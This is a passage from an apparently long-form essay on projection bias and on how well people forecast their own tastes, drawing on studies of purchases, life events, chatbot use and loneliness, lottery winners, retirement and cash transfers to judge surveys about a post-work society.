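Busse and colleagues studied much larger purchases, using more than 40 million sales of new and used vehicles in the United States. They compared each week's weather with what was normal for that place and time of year, to exclude the sensible tendency to buy a convertible in spring. When it was 20°F warmer than usual, convertibles' share of sales rose by 0.22 percentage points from a base of 2.6%, an increase of 8.5%. A warm week in November also had this effect, but extra warmth made no difference when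 the weather was already hot. A snowstorm of about ten inches raised the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles by about two percentage points over the next two to three weeks, from a base of 33.5%. Fewer people bought black cars when it was warm and sunny.

They checked several explanations other than projection bias. Convertible sales did not drop soon after a sunny week, as they should have if buyers had merely brought forward a purchase they already planned. Warm days make it easier to test-drive a car with the roof down, but clear skies raised sales too, and the weather influenced even previous convertible owners, who had little to learn from a test drive. Owners were also more likely to trade a vehicle in quickly if they had bought it in unusual weather, similar to the pattern with the returned coats.

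Present bias is a more serious rival explanation. Someone who cares a great deal about today might buy a convertible to enjoy driving it home in the sun. Busse and colleagues reply that people keep cars for years, so even a very strong preference for immediate pleasure could not easily account for the size of the effect. They found a cleaner test in the housing market. Buyers paid about 0.4% more (roughly $1,600) for a house with a swimming pool when they signed the contract in summer rather than winter, but on average they signed about two months before the sale closed. Someone who signs in August and moves in during October has to wait until the following year to enjoy the pool she paid extra for.

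Central air conditioning also added more to house prices in summer, but Busse and colleagues found no seasonal change in the value of fireplaces, which one would expect people to want more in cold weather.

Salience is harder to rule out. Like focalism, it is an error of attention, in which people give too much weight to whatever stands out. On a sunny day, a car buyer with projection bias wants an open roof and assumes she will want it nearly as much in February. If salience is at work, the sunshine makes her think about the roof instead of the luggage space, though she might predict her February tastes quite accurately if the dealer asked. She buys the convertible in both cases, so sales figures do not distinguish the two explanations. When the car results were published in a journal as *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015), the title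 no longer included the term "projection bias", and the abstract listed it beside present bias and salience.

Later work on weather has the same difficulty. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* reports that the weather at the time of booking heavily influenced advance sales for an open-air cinema. Customers could have looked up a reliable forecast for the evening of the film, and sunshine when they booked had no bearing on how much they would enjoy it. They may have projected their current mood onto that evening, thought too much about the weather, or taken one fine day as a sign of more to come. The last would be a mistake about the future weather rather than about their own tastes.

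*Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* reports that on hot days, people bought more air conditioners, searched less before buying and ended up with less efficient units. Models of memory and attention can explain this, so heat may affect purchases by narrowing what people think about.

The two explanations call for different remedies in a survey about life without work. If salience is skewing a respondent's answers, perhaps because she read about layoffs that morning, a pollster could reduce the problem by interviewing people on many different days. That wouldn't help if she is projecting the tastes she has after twenty years of work, because she would have those tastes on any day.

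### Working backwards from a survey answer

If a pollster knew a respondent's α, she could reverse the formula and recover the taste that the respondent will really have:

true future taste = (reported forecast − α × present taste) / (1 − α)

Before the driver stops working, we have only her present rating of 3 and her forecast of 4. With an α of 0.4, close to the snack and mug figures, the formula gives (4 − 1.2)/0.6, or about 4.7, so she would still be lukewarm about a post-work society. With an α of 0.8, it gives (4 − 2.4)/0.2, or 8, so she would be enthusiastic. With an α of 0.9, it gives 13, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

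The result varies so much because the formula divides the one-point change she foresees by 1 − α. An α of 0.4 multiplies that point by 1.7, and an α of 0.8 multiplies it by 5. Any random error in her answer is multiplied by the same factor. If a better mood had led her to say 5 instead of 4, the corrected rating at an α of 0.8 would rise from 8 to 13. A pollster can average out moods by asking thousands of people, but a larger sample won't correct a wrong α.

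The correction can also lower the estimated rating of a life without work. If the driver expects to like it less over time and predicts a 2, an α of 0.4 puts her true future rating at about 1.3. If she predicts no change, the formula returns her present rating of 3 for every α below 1. When α is 1, the formula gives no estimate, because her forecast reflects only her present taste and contains no information about the future. The formula therefore cannot distinguish complete projection bias from a lasting value, since respondents of both kinds give 3 as their present and predicted ratings.

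To try this, a pollster would need respondents to rate both how much they would like such a life with their present tastes and how much they expect to like it later. A single question about whether they would like to live in a post-work society doesn't cleanly measure either. The formula also applies only to people's forecasts of their own tastes, so it offers no correction when someone rejects such a life for other reasons.

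A pollster would also need the right α, and Loewenstein and colleagues warn against assuming that one value fits every case. They point out that a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine may predict her tastes when thirsty much better than her tastes as an addict. People may also be better at predicting in one direction than in the other. *Probe* (2023) describes a model for product recommendation systems that lets α differ between users and between items, with separate values for overestimating and underestimating a future preference. Such a system can learn from many purchases, but a pollster has no comparable record of people moving in and out of post-work societies, so she would have to use an α estimated from studies of snacks or mugs.

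### States that people know and states they do not

Hunger and cold weather are very familiar states. Read and van Leeuwen deliberately chose an everyday situation, and people who had been hungry thousands of times still let their present appetite influence their choice of snack for the following week. Kaufmann cites this as evidence that experience does not eliminate the bias. People are unlikely to do better with a state they have never been in.

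There are some signs that people predict their reactions less accurately when they have never experienced the state in question. Read and van Leeuwen mention an experiment in which people who had not yet held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Loewenstein and colleagues cite figures on American high-school smokers. Of those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might still be smoking in five years, and 42% were. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, 68% expected to be smoking, and 80% still smoked at least half a pack. The occasional smokers, who had yet to find out what addiction is like, were further off. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that part of the occasional smokers' error may have been too much faith in their own willpower.

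This would suggest an α above 0.4 for life without work, perhaps well above it, but the evidence isn't enough to estimate a value. The evidence also concerns changes whose direction people could guess, such as hunger making food more attractive. People disagree about whether twenty years without a job would make a life without work more or less attractive, and if respondents have the direction wrong, no value of α can correct their answers.

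In Amsterdam, Read and van Leeuwen could find out what hungry people wanted by asking hungry people. Without that group's 78%, they would have had no baseline for measuring the full workers' error. Researchers have made similar comparisons for illness and other major life events, where some people have already been through the change. For a post-work society, a pollster can ask only people who grew up expecting to work, which fills one row of the table. The other row needs people who have lived for years in a society where nobody is expected to have a job.

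## Forecasts compared with what people later reported

The snack and mug experiments took hours or days. To test whether people misjudge a lasting change, researchers have to record a forecast and later ask the same people how they feel. They have done this over five years with people who lost a spouse, a job or their health, over one year with kidney patients, and over fifteen minutes with people who tried a chatbot.

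Such studies are hard to arrange because nobody knows in advance who will lose a spouse. Long-running surveys avoid this problem because interviewers ask everyone the same questions every year, and each year some respondents become widowed or unemployed.

### Six life events in Germany

*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) uses data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year. From 1991 to 2004, interviewers asked people, "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?" and then how satisfied they expected to be in five years, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The data contain over 180,000 observations, each consisting of one person's answers in one year.

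Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecasts people made in their first interview after the event with the satisfaction they reported five years later. A widow had therefore already lost her husband and had to predict only her recovery. A bus driver has a harder task when a pollster asks her about a post-work society, because she still has her job and must imagine both losing it and what follows.

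Odermatt and Stutzer measured each person's answers against those the same person gave more than three years before the event, because some people are always gloomy and would forecast too low whatever happened to them. They also adjusted for age, since young people tend to expect too much of the future and old people too little. The table shows the results as differences, in points, from people's earlier level. A negative error means the forecast was too pessimistic.

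| Event | Satisfaction in the first year | Forecast for five years later | Satisfaction five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

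Widowed people expected to regain only half of the satisfaction they had lost, but they regained all of it. Their forecasts were too low by 0.634 points, a little over a third of the standard deviation, the typical spread in satisfaction between people. Newly unemployed and disabled people were also too pessimistic, although neither group recovered completely. Newly married people were too optimistic.

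The errors for disability and marriage are less certain because chance could fairly easily produce errors of that size. The marriage error also shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people who had given both a forecast and a later report. They found no reliable error for separation and divorce. People who had just separated were unhappy but correctly expected to recover fully within five years.

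Odermatt and Stutzer also calculated α, the weight of the present in a forecast. It was about 0.50 for widowhood, 0.33 for unemployment, 0.56 for disability and 0.48 for marriage. These values are close to those for snacks and mugs, but they also include errors in predicting events, not just tastes. For example, a widow who unexpectedly finds a new partner raises α even if she predicted her tastes perfectly.

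The same forecast can also look too hopeful or too gloomy depending on when someone checks it. Newly unemployed people expected to be 0.38 points below their usual level after five years. They were 0.46 points below it one to two years after losing their jobs, and 0.30 points below a year later. If the researchers had checked the forecasts against the second year, they would have concluded that the forecasts were slightly too optimistic.

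Gloomy people might also be more likely to lose their jobs, for instance if low spirits make them worse at their work. This would make the forecasts of the newly unemployed pessimistic. Odermatt and Stutzer tested this with 358 people who became unemployed when their workplace closed, since a closure affects cheerful and gloomy employees alike. These people were too pessimistic by 0.49 points, more than twice the figure for unemployed people in general. The sample is small, so the exact size of the error is uncertain, but the result makes it unlikely that the error arises because pessimists lose their jobs more often.

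### Unforeseen adaptation or unforeseen luck

A widow's forecast can be too low because she underestimates how well she will get used to living alone, or because she wrongly expects to stay alone. Only the first is a mistake about her future tastes. The interviewers did not ask people what they expected to happen to them, so Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at people whose situation stayed the same for five years.

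A woman who is still a widow after five years cannot have been too pessimistic about finding a new partner. She was too hopeful if she had given herself a one-in-four chance, and right if she had given herself none. If her forecast was nevertheless too low, she must have misjudged something else, most plausibly how she would come to feel about living alone.

People who stayed widowed had underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.63 points, almost exactly as much as widowed people in general. People whose disability did not improve had underestimated theirs by 0.32 points. Couples who stayed married had still been slightly too optimistic, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

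The test does not exclude every mistake about circumstances. A widow may have wrongly feared that she would have to sell the house or that her friends would stop inviting her. Very pessimistic people may also be less likely to find a new partner, and so be overrepresented among those who stay widowed. Odermatt and Stutzer looked for signs of this and found none, though their data were limited.

The few people who stayed unemployed for five years did not adapt and had, if anything, been too optimistic. Newly unemployed people in general may therefore have been too pessimistic more because they later found work than because they got used to life without it. This makes their forecasting error much weaker evidence about a post-work society than it first appears.

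### Kidney patients

Medical researchers often compare patients with people who have never had the illness. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance in which members of the public rated life on dialysis 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. The public seems to underestimate how well people get used to dialysis. But the ratings come from different people, and patients who cope badly may be less likely to live long enough, or feel well enough, to take part.

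Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel avoided this problem by following patients waiting for a kidney transplant. They asked each patient to predict her quality of life in a year, both with and without a transplant. A year later, patients who had received a kidney rated their quality of life lower than they had predicted, and patients who had not received one rated theirs higher. The patients had therefore overestimated how much a transplant would affect their quality of life.

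Projection bias could explain why patients expected too much of a new kidney. A person who longs for health may not foresee how ordinary it will feel. Projection bias less easily explains why patients were too gloomy about another year without a transplant. Their kidneys were already failing, so those who had got used to that could have relied on their present tastes to predict how they would feel. Perhaps some were still adapting. Or perhaps, when asked, they imagined the disappointment of going without a transplant and forgot how little of an ordinary day they would spend thinking about it.

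A transplant does improve patients' lives. *Is HRQOL in dialysis associated with patient survival or graft function* (HRQOL stands for health-related quality of life) reports how 110 patients rated their lives before and after a transplant, on scales where higher is better. Their average score for the burden of kidney disease rose from 39 to 73, while their score for social support rose only from 78 to 83. Another 32 recipients dropped out, most of them because of mental deterioration or long hospital stays, so the typical recipient probably gained less. Even so, patients on the waiting list were right to expect a better life with a new kidney, though they misjudged how much better it would be.

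### Whether the ratings can be trusted

A dialysis patient who rates her life at 0.56 may mean that it is good for someone on dialysis. She could feel as bad as the public imagines but use the scale differently. The same could happen in the German panel if widowed people gradually began to rate a mediocre year 7 instead of 6.

Odermatt and Stutzer tested for this with a question that asked people to rate their satisfaction a year earlier. If a widow had become more generous with her numbers, she would now rate last year higher than she did at the time. They found no significant difference after widowhood or unemployment, and could not run the test properly for disability or marriage. The test would miss a change in the scale if people remembered and repeated the number they gave last time. It would probably also miss a drift of a tenth of a point a year, which would add up to half a point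 over five years. That is most of the error for widowhood, so the objection remains serious.

Another objection, from the psychologist Levine and her colleagues, is that forecasting studies create the error they find by drawing people's attention to the event. The German interviewers avoided this by asking about life in general. In five of the years, however, they asked about changes in the family immediately before the satisfaction questions, and forecasts in those years did not differ significantly from forecasts in the other years. A pollster who asks about a post-work society cannot avoid the problem this way, because she has to describe the society.

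The interviewers always asked about present satisfaction before asking for the forecast, so people may have chosen a second number close to the first. That can't be the whole explanation, because recently separated people predicted a full recovery just after reporting low satisfaction. Errors were at least as large among the third or so of respondents who filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer present, so they probably weren't caused by reluctance to give a stranger an honest forecast, such as a widow's expectation that she will be over her husband's death in five years.

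Even if the ratings are accurate, patients may still be willing to give up a lot for a cure. Health economists often measure quality of life by asking people how much of their remaining life they would give up to be healthy. On that method, a rating of 0.56 means that a patient with ten years to live would give up more than four of them. This suggests that the illness still matters a lot to her, even if she has adapted to it.

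Researchers who emphasise adaptation can reply that her offer depends on a forecast, and that people on the waiting list expected too much of a transplant. Correcting for this might lower her offer from four years to three or two, but probably not to zero, because recipients did gain a good deal. She may also want a cure for reasons that have little to do with her mood. She might want to visit her sister in Canada without arranging dialysis there, and want this just as much on a day when she feels fine.

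### Feeling better and wanting something else

The German panel measured only how satisfied people were, so it cannot show whether their values changed, or how well people forecast such changes. For example, a widow can be as content as she ever was and still wish above all that her husband were alive.

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) describes six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one, participants rated how important ten basic values were to them. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the forecasts of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds thought they had changed since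 30.

At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered. For values, the gap was smaller among older people but did not disappear. Quoidbach and colleagues found the same pattern for personality and for preferences such as favourite music, favourite food and best friend. People seem to think they have changed a great deal but have now mostly finished changing.

Critics point out that the forecasts and the memories came from different people, and that memories of one's former self are unreliable. People who like to think they have grown may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their personality results against changes measured in an earlier survey, and concluded that at least part of the gap between forecasts and memories came from mistaken forecasts. They also asked about favourites because people remember those more reliably. The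 comparison for values, which matter most for surveys about a post-work society, depends more on memory.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised the separate objection on his blog that people may know they will change but not in which direction. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 2 or at 6. If she has to give one number, her best guess is 4, and the researcher records that she expects no change. Ten years later her rating is 6, and she reports a change of two points. Her answers look the same as those of someone under an illusion, even though she made no mistake.

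This objection seems weaker for favourites, because participants could say they expected a different favourite band without naming it. But suppose everyone thinks there is a 40% chance that their favourite band will change. Each person's best yes-or-no answer is "no", yet ten years later 40% of them report a change. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking for a probability. A pollster could also ask the driver for one, because if she says only that she will still value work in ten years, she may be certain of it or may think it only slightly more likely than not.

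Some researchers have measured the same people's values before and after a major event, which avoids relying on memory. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo found that Finnish women gave more weight to values such as security and tradition after becoming mothers. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo surveyed people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. Soon after the move, the migrants cared more about security and the welfare of others, and less about power and achievement. Some of these changes had reversed by a later survey, so a survey taken shortly after a major event may reflect a temporary reaction. Neither study measured how well people foresaw the changes in their values.

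Preferences can also change within weeks while feelings stay much the same. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants said before and after the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who talked to ChatGPT about personal matters, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those who stuck to impersonal topics. Yet the trial detected no significant effect of the topic on loneliness.

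It is unclear whether these people's values had changed. Shi and colleagues think good experiences taught participants that AI gives better emotional support than they had assumed. If so, participants still wanted a good listener and had changed only their beliefs about whether AI could be one.

### Chatbots and loneliness

AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, are one of the few parts of life with widespread AI that people can already try. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) asked people how lonely they expected to feel after fifteen minutes with one, then let them talk to it. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help. On a scale from 0 to 100, they expected their loneliness to be 43.6 but reported 34.5 afterwards.

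This group had only 54 people, and the researchers had excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, although the results were similar when they included most of these people. The chatbot also ran on a version of GPT-3, a much weaker model than those available now. Other participants watched YouTube for fifteen minutes and also felt less lonely than they had expected, by about eight points. They were almost certainly familiar with YouTube, so the novelty of chatbots is probably not the whole explanation. People who talked to another human made no significant error in their forecasts.

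De Freitas and colleagues then ran a week-long experiment with a better chatbot. One group of 246 people predicted how much a daily fifteen-minute conversation would reduce their loneliness, and another 314 people had the conversations. The first group predicted an average drop of 4.4 points per session, and the second reported 5.9. This difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled all seven days, but not on any single day. The more appropriate test, which accounted for the same people answering seven times, also found no significant difference. So there is fair evidence that people underestimated the effect of a single conversation in 2023, but little evidence that they underestimated the effect of a week of conversations in 2024. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's popularity may have raised expectations in between.

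Each of these drops is the difference between a person's loneliness just before a conversation and just after it. Another group, who only answered the loneliness questions every day, also became less lonely over the week, so the experiment is better evidence of relief after each conversation than of relief that builds up.

Chatbots' results are worse over longer periods. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which students texted a chatbot or a fellow student, or kept a journal. The chatbot improved students' mood, but after two weeks only those who had texted another student were less lonely. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. The researchers think that being able to care for someone may itself reduce loneliness.

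The largest trial took place in France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

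Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues described how the conversations might help or harm people in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). People might sort out their feelings with the AI's help and then get on better with their friends, or they might brood on their problems and see less of other people. The results fit the less hopeful account, as the researchers found that the conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with their lives, more depressed and more likely to eat dinner alone. They had designed the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so these effects could be real but small for most people.

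Participants nevertheless tended to enjoy the conversations, Osmonbekov reports, which fits with what De Freitas and colleagues found. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel better after each conversation. If he also turns down two dinners with friends that month, he may be lonelier by the end of it, and he would not have been able to tell from the conversations that this was happening.

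*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in March 2026, covers a longer period but gives weaker evidence about cause. The study followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who began to use social chatbots more tended to become lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the reverse pattern, in which people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Since nobody assigned people to use chatbots, something else, such as a divorce, could have increased both chatbot use and loneliness.

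Using AI for practical tasks may also make people lonelier and reduce their contact with others. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead of the AI. The group's mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

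These effects are small, and people who would not give up AI for $40 a week did not take part. But the results suggest a downside of using AI that would be hard to foresee. Someone who asks an AI how to fix a tap gets a good answer, and has no reason to notice that she would otherwise have rung her brother. In a post-work society she might have far fewer reasons to ring him, but also far more time to do so. A study in which people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks cannot show which would matter more.

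People can therefore expect too little or too much from the same technology. Someone who has never tried an AI companion may expect too little from the first conversation. If she enjoys it and assumes that a month of these conversations will make her less lonely, the French results suggest that she expects too much. This is an inference, because the plan for the French trial did not include a question about what participants expected. If people do make this mistake, they are wrong about the direction of change, so the formula for α does not fit them.

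Pollsters who ask about life in a post-work society should therefore specify which period of that life they mean. If they don't, the driver may picture her first free month while her neighbour pictures his tenth year, and they could give opposite answers even if they agreed about both periods.

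## Evidence from people who live without paid work

Workers who answer a poll have to imagine what their tenth year without a job would be like, but many retired people, homemakers and long-term unemployed people have lived through one. Some lottery winners could also afford to stop working. If projection bias explains why most people reject a life without paid work, those who have tried it should like it better than those who only imagine it.

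### What lottery winners do

Since the 1950s, pollsters have asked workers whether they would keep working if they won enough money to live comfortably for the rest of their lives. About two-thirds of Americans consistently say yes, according to research by the psychologist Highhouse described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers*. When Gallup asked about a $10 million prize in August 2013, 31% of workers said they would stop working, compared with around 40% in its polls before the 2008 recession.

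Real lottery winners seem to quit work less often. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, analysed answers from 117 people who had won an average of $3.63 million, mostly in Ohio. One of them, a 64-year-old bus driver who won $20 million, called the prize "just a bonus that came my way" and expected to work as before.

However, only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and those who had quit may have been more or less willing to reply than those who kept working. There is also no reliable figure for how many winners of very large prizes quit, and earlier studies conflict. Arvey and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Kaplan in which nearly 80% of million-dollar winners had quit, and a later one in which 11% of winners had.

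In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used Swedish tax records covering about 200,000 lottery players, so their findings did not depend on winners' replies. They compared people with the same chance of winning, such as subscribers with equal numbers of tickets in the same draw, so only luck decided who won more. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) reduced the working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%. Winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower for more than ten years.

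Georgarakos, Jappelli and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Supply Response to Windfall Gains*, asked 9,438 workers in six euro-area countries to imagine winning a randomly chosen amount between €5,000 and €100,000. Overall, 81% said they would work the same hours over the next year and 5% said they would stop working. The table compares these answers and Gallup's with what actual winners did.

| Group | Prize | Result |
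|---|---|---|
| American workers imagining a prize (Gallup) | $10 million | 31% would stop working |
| American winners (Arvey and colleagues) | $3.63 million on average | 14.5% stopped working |
| Euro-area workers imagining a prize (Georgarakos and colleagues) | €100,000 | 3.5 points fewer would keep working than with €5,000 |
| Swedish winners (Cesarini and colleagues) | About $140,000 | 2 points fewer were in work |

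People who imagined winning a prize were more inclined to stop working than people who actually won one, for both large and moderate prizes. The prizes, countries and years differ, so the size of the gap is not very informative. But the comparison provides no evidence that workers exaggerate how attached they are to working.

In *Labor Supply*, Kimball and Shapiro provide similar evidence from a survey that asked Americans to imagine winning a sweepstake that would pay them their family's income every year for life. From the answers, they estimated that people would work about 1% more if their pay were temporarily 1% higher. A model that Cesarini and colleagues fitted to real lottery winners gave an increase of only 0.15%. However, most of the survey respondents were approaching retirement, and older people may find it easier to imagine stopping work.

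Winners may also have kept working for reasons other than liking it. One million kronor was about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, too little for a winner in her forties to live on until her pension began. Even a multimillionaire may go to work because her friends are there all day.

"I would keep working" can also mean working in a different job. Paulsen (2008), in *Economically Forced to Work*, reviewed 22 surveys on the lottery question and argued that researchers had overestimated people's commitment to work because they grouped those who would stay in their job with those who wanted a different one. Jacobs's finding that most workers would leave their current job for a guaranteed income fits this argument. Yet the Swedish winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation. Perhaps their prizes were too small to make changing careers feel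 safe, or perhaps people who want to leave a job find reasons to stay once they can afford to go.

Arvey and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of a lottery prize and how central winners considered work to their lives. If losing the need to work changed people's values, the biggest winners should have cared least about work. But with only 117 winners, the study could have missed a modest change, and most of them still had jobs. Among those with large prizes, the ones who considered work central were much less likely to have quit. However, the researchers asked how central work was only after the win, and people who had kept their jobs may have called work important to explain why they stayed.

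Some Swedish lottery winners tried life without work while keeping the option of going back. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports a 2005 survey in which about 24% of winners had taken full-time unpaid leave and fewer than 12% had quit, so at least half of those who took leave had not quit. This resembles the experiment a pollster would want, but someone who returned after a year may have missed her job or may just have wanted to save the rest of the money.

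Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery winners 5 to 22 years after their win. Large prizes had made people more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. However, most winners had kept working, so this is evidence about having money rather than about living without a job.

### Retiring from a job and from unemployment

Far more people leave work by retiring than by winning a lottery. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used interviews from the German Socio-Economic Panel between 1984 and 2009 to follow people from their working lives into retirement. Among the just over 2,100 who retired from a job, average life satisfaction was 7.17 out of 10 in the last interview before retirement and 7.16 in the first one after. About 31% became more satisfied, 31% less satisfied, and the rest gave the same rating.

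On average, employed Germans therefore lost nothing by this measure when they gave up their jobs for good. The study mostly covered people who did not intend to work again, which leaves out many who resented having to stop. Other studies in Germany and the United States have found lower wellbeing among people forced to retire than among those who chose to.

Another 696 people had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired. Retirement barely changed their days, because they had no job before or after it. Yet their average satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 and stayed near the new level in the following years. Hetschko and colleagues attribute the rise to a social norm that able-bodied adults of working age should have a job. Unemployed people fall short of this norm, in others' eyes and their own, until they retire, because it does not apply to pensioners.

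Retirement brings other changes that could explain the gain in well-being. Household income rose by about 6%, but the gain remained after the researchers adjusted for income, health and family circumstances. Retirement also ends the search for a job. People who had been searching seemed to gain more, but those who had not also gained. Relief at having a secure income is harder to rule out, because a pensioner need not worry that an official will stop her payments, and adjusting for the amount she receives does not capture this security.

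German rules obliged many of the long-term unemployed to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. Hetschko and colleagues report a larger gain among people who had no say in the timing, so the gain does not simply reflect people retiring when they started to feel better. They also found a larger gain among men, which they take as support for their explanation, since people of that generation expected men in particular to have jobs. Women who had been unemployed earlier in life seemed to gain about as much as men did, while other women gained almost nothing.

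Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel (2019), in *Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed*, repeated the comparison with 2,163 people in 12 European countries. People who retired from unemployment gained 0.36 points more than people who retired from a job, though not in Sweden, Belgium or Poland. The extra gain was 0.42 among 139 people who had lost their jobs involuntarily and 0.08 among 43 who had left by choice. Homemakers showed no clear change when they began to call themselves retired. We would expect this pattern if retirement helps mainly people who felt they ought to have a job, although 43 people are too few to rule out a larger gain among those who left by choice. The study also had no comparison group of people who stayed unemployed, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

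These results concern how people judge their lives as a whole, and their moods can be quite different. Hetschko and colleagues cite a study by Knabe and others in which long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as employed people did. They were sadder when doing similar things, but they spent the hours that others spent at work on things that were more enjoyable than working. They still rated their lives much lower. So our bus driver may well be wrong if she expects her days without work to be miserable, but under present norms she would be right if she expects to think less of her life.

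### Jahoda's theory of what jobs supply

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before, but they borrowed fewer library books, and many of the men lost track of how they spent their days.

Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides a wage: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, status, and regular activity. On this view, an unemployed person suffers even if the state replaces her whole wage. That would explain why studies repeatedly find that unemployment reduces life satisfaction by more than the lost income can account for.

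A norm to work would explain the same finding, so researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different results, such as retirement. Retirees lose the structure, contact, purpose and activity of a job, so Jahoda's theory seems to predict that they will be less satisfied, but on average German retirees were not. Unemployed people who retire gain none of these four things, but they gain a respectable status, and their satisfaction rises. Jahoda included status among the five benefits of employment, so these results do not refute her theory. They suggest that status matters more than the other four, and a person's status can change with other people's expectations, without anyone getting a job.

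Hetschko and colleagues also cite studies that compare places. Clark found that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people in Britain was smaller where unemployment was higher, and later studies found the same in Australia, South Africa and Germany. Stutzer and Lalive measured local norms about work by how people had voted on cutting unemployment benefits, and found that the gap was smaller where voters showed a weaker work ethic.

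A smaller gap does not always mean unemployed people are better off. When a region loses jobs, people who still have one may worry about losing it and become less satisfied. An unemployed man in such a region also has more company during the day, one of the things Jahoda thought jobs supplied. The voting results are less open to these objections.

Kamerāde and colleagues used a British panel of about 70,000 people to study how much paid work people need to protect their mental health. People who moved from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less had noticeably better mental health, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. One day's work cannot give much structure to the other six, but it lets someone say that she has a job and may provide enough company to make a difference, so both Jahoda's theory and the norm could explain part of the result.

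Activities other than paid work can also provide much of what Jahoda listed. Stevenson cites research showing that lower-income workers feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire. She also describes a Japanese government survey that asked people about *ikigai*, the feeling that life is worth living. People who volunteered and took part in their communities reported more of it, and these activities mattered much more than income. But people who already feel that life is worth living may be more willing to volunteer.

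The history of American housewives is less encouraging. In the mid-twentieth century, society approved of married women who had no paid job, so they were not breaking a norm to work. According to Stevenson, they found meaning in raising children, running a household and keeping up ties with neighbours and congregations. Washing machines and processed food then made much of their labour unnecessary, but standards rose, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that this activity no longer served a compelling purpose, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name".

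This supports Jahoda's view that people need a purpose as well as approval. The women's situation resembled a post-work society in one respect, because machines had made their efforts less necessary. But these women were also shut out of many careers. Their unhappiness may have come from having too few choices, and if so, a society with more ways to spend a life might avoid it.

### Guaranteed payments and shorter weeks

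In cash trials, researchers can choose at random who receives an income without having to work for it. The American nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years from 2020, and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment reduced the share of people in work by about two percentage points and the average working week by about 1.3 hours. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They felt less stressed in the first year, but by the second year they were doing no better than the comparison group.

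In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen and its research partners gave just over 100 people €1,200 a month for three years. The recipients were 21 to 40 years old and lived alone. Like the comparison group, they worked about 40 hours a week on average, but they were more satisfied with their lives.

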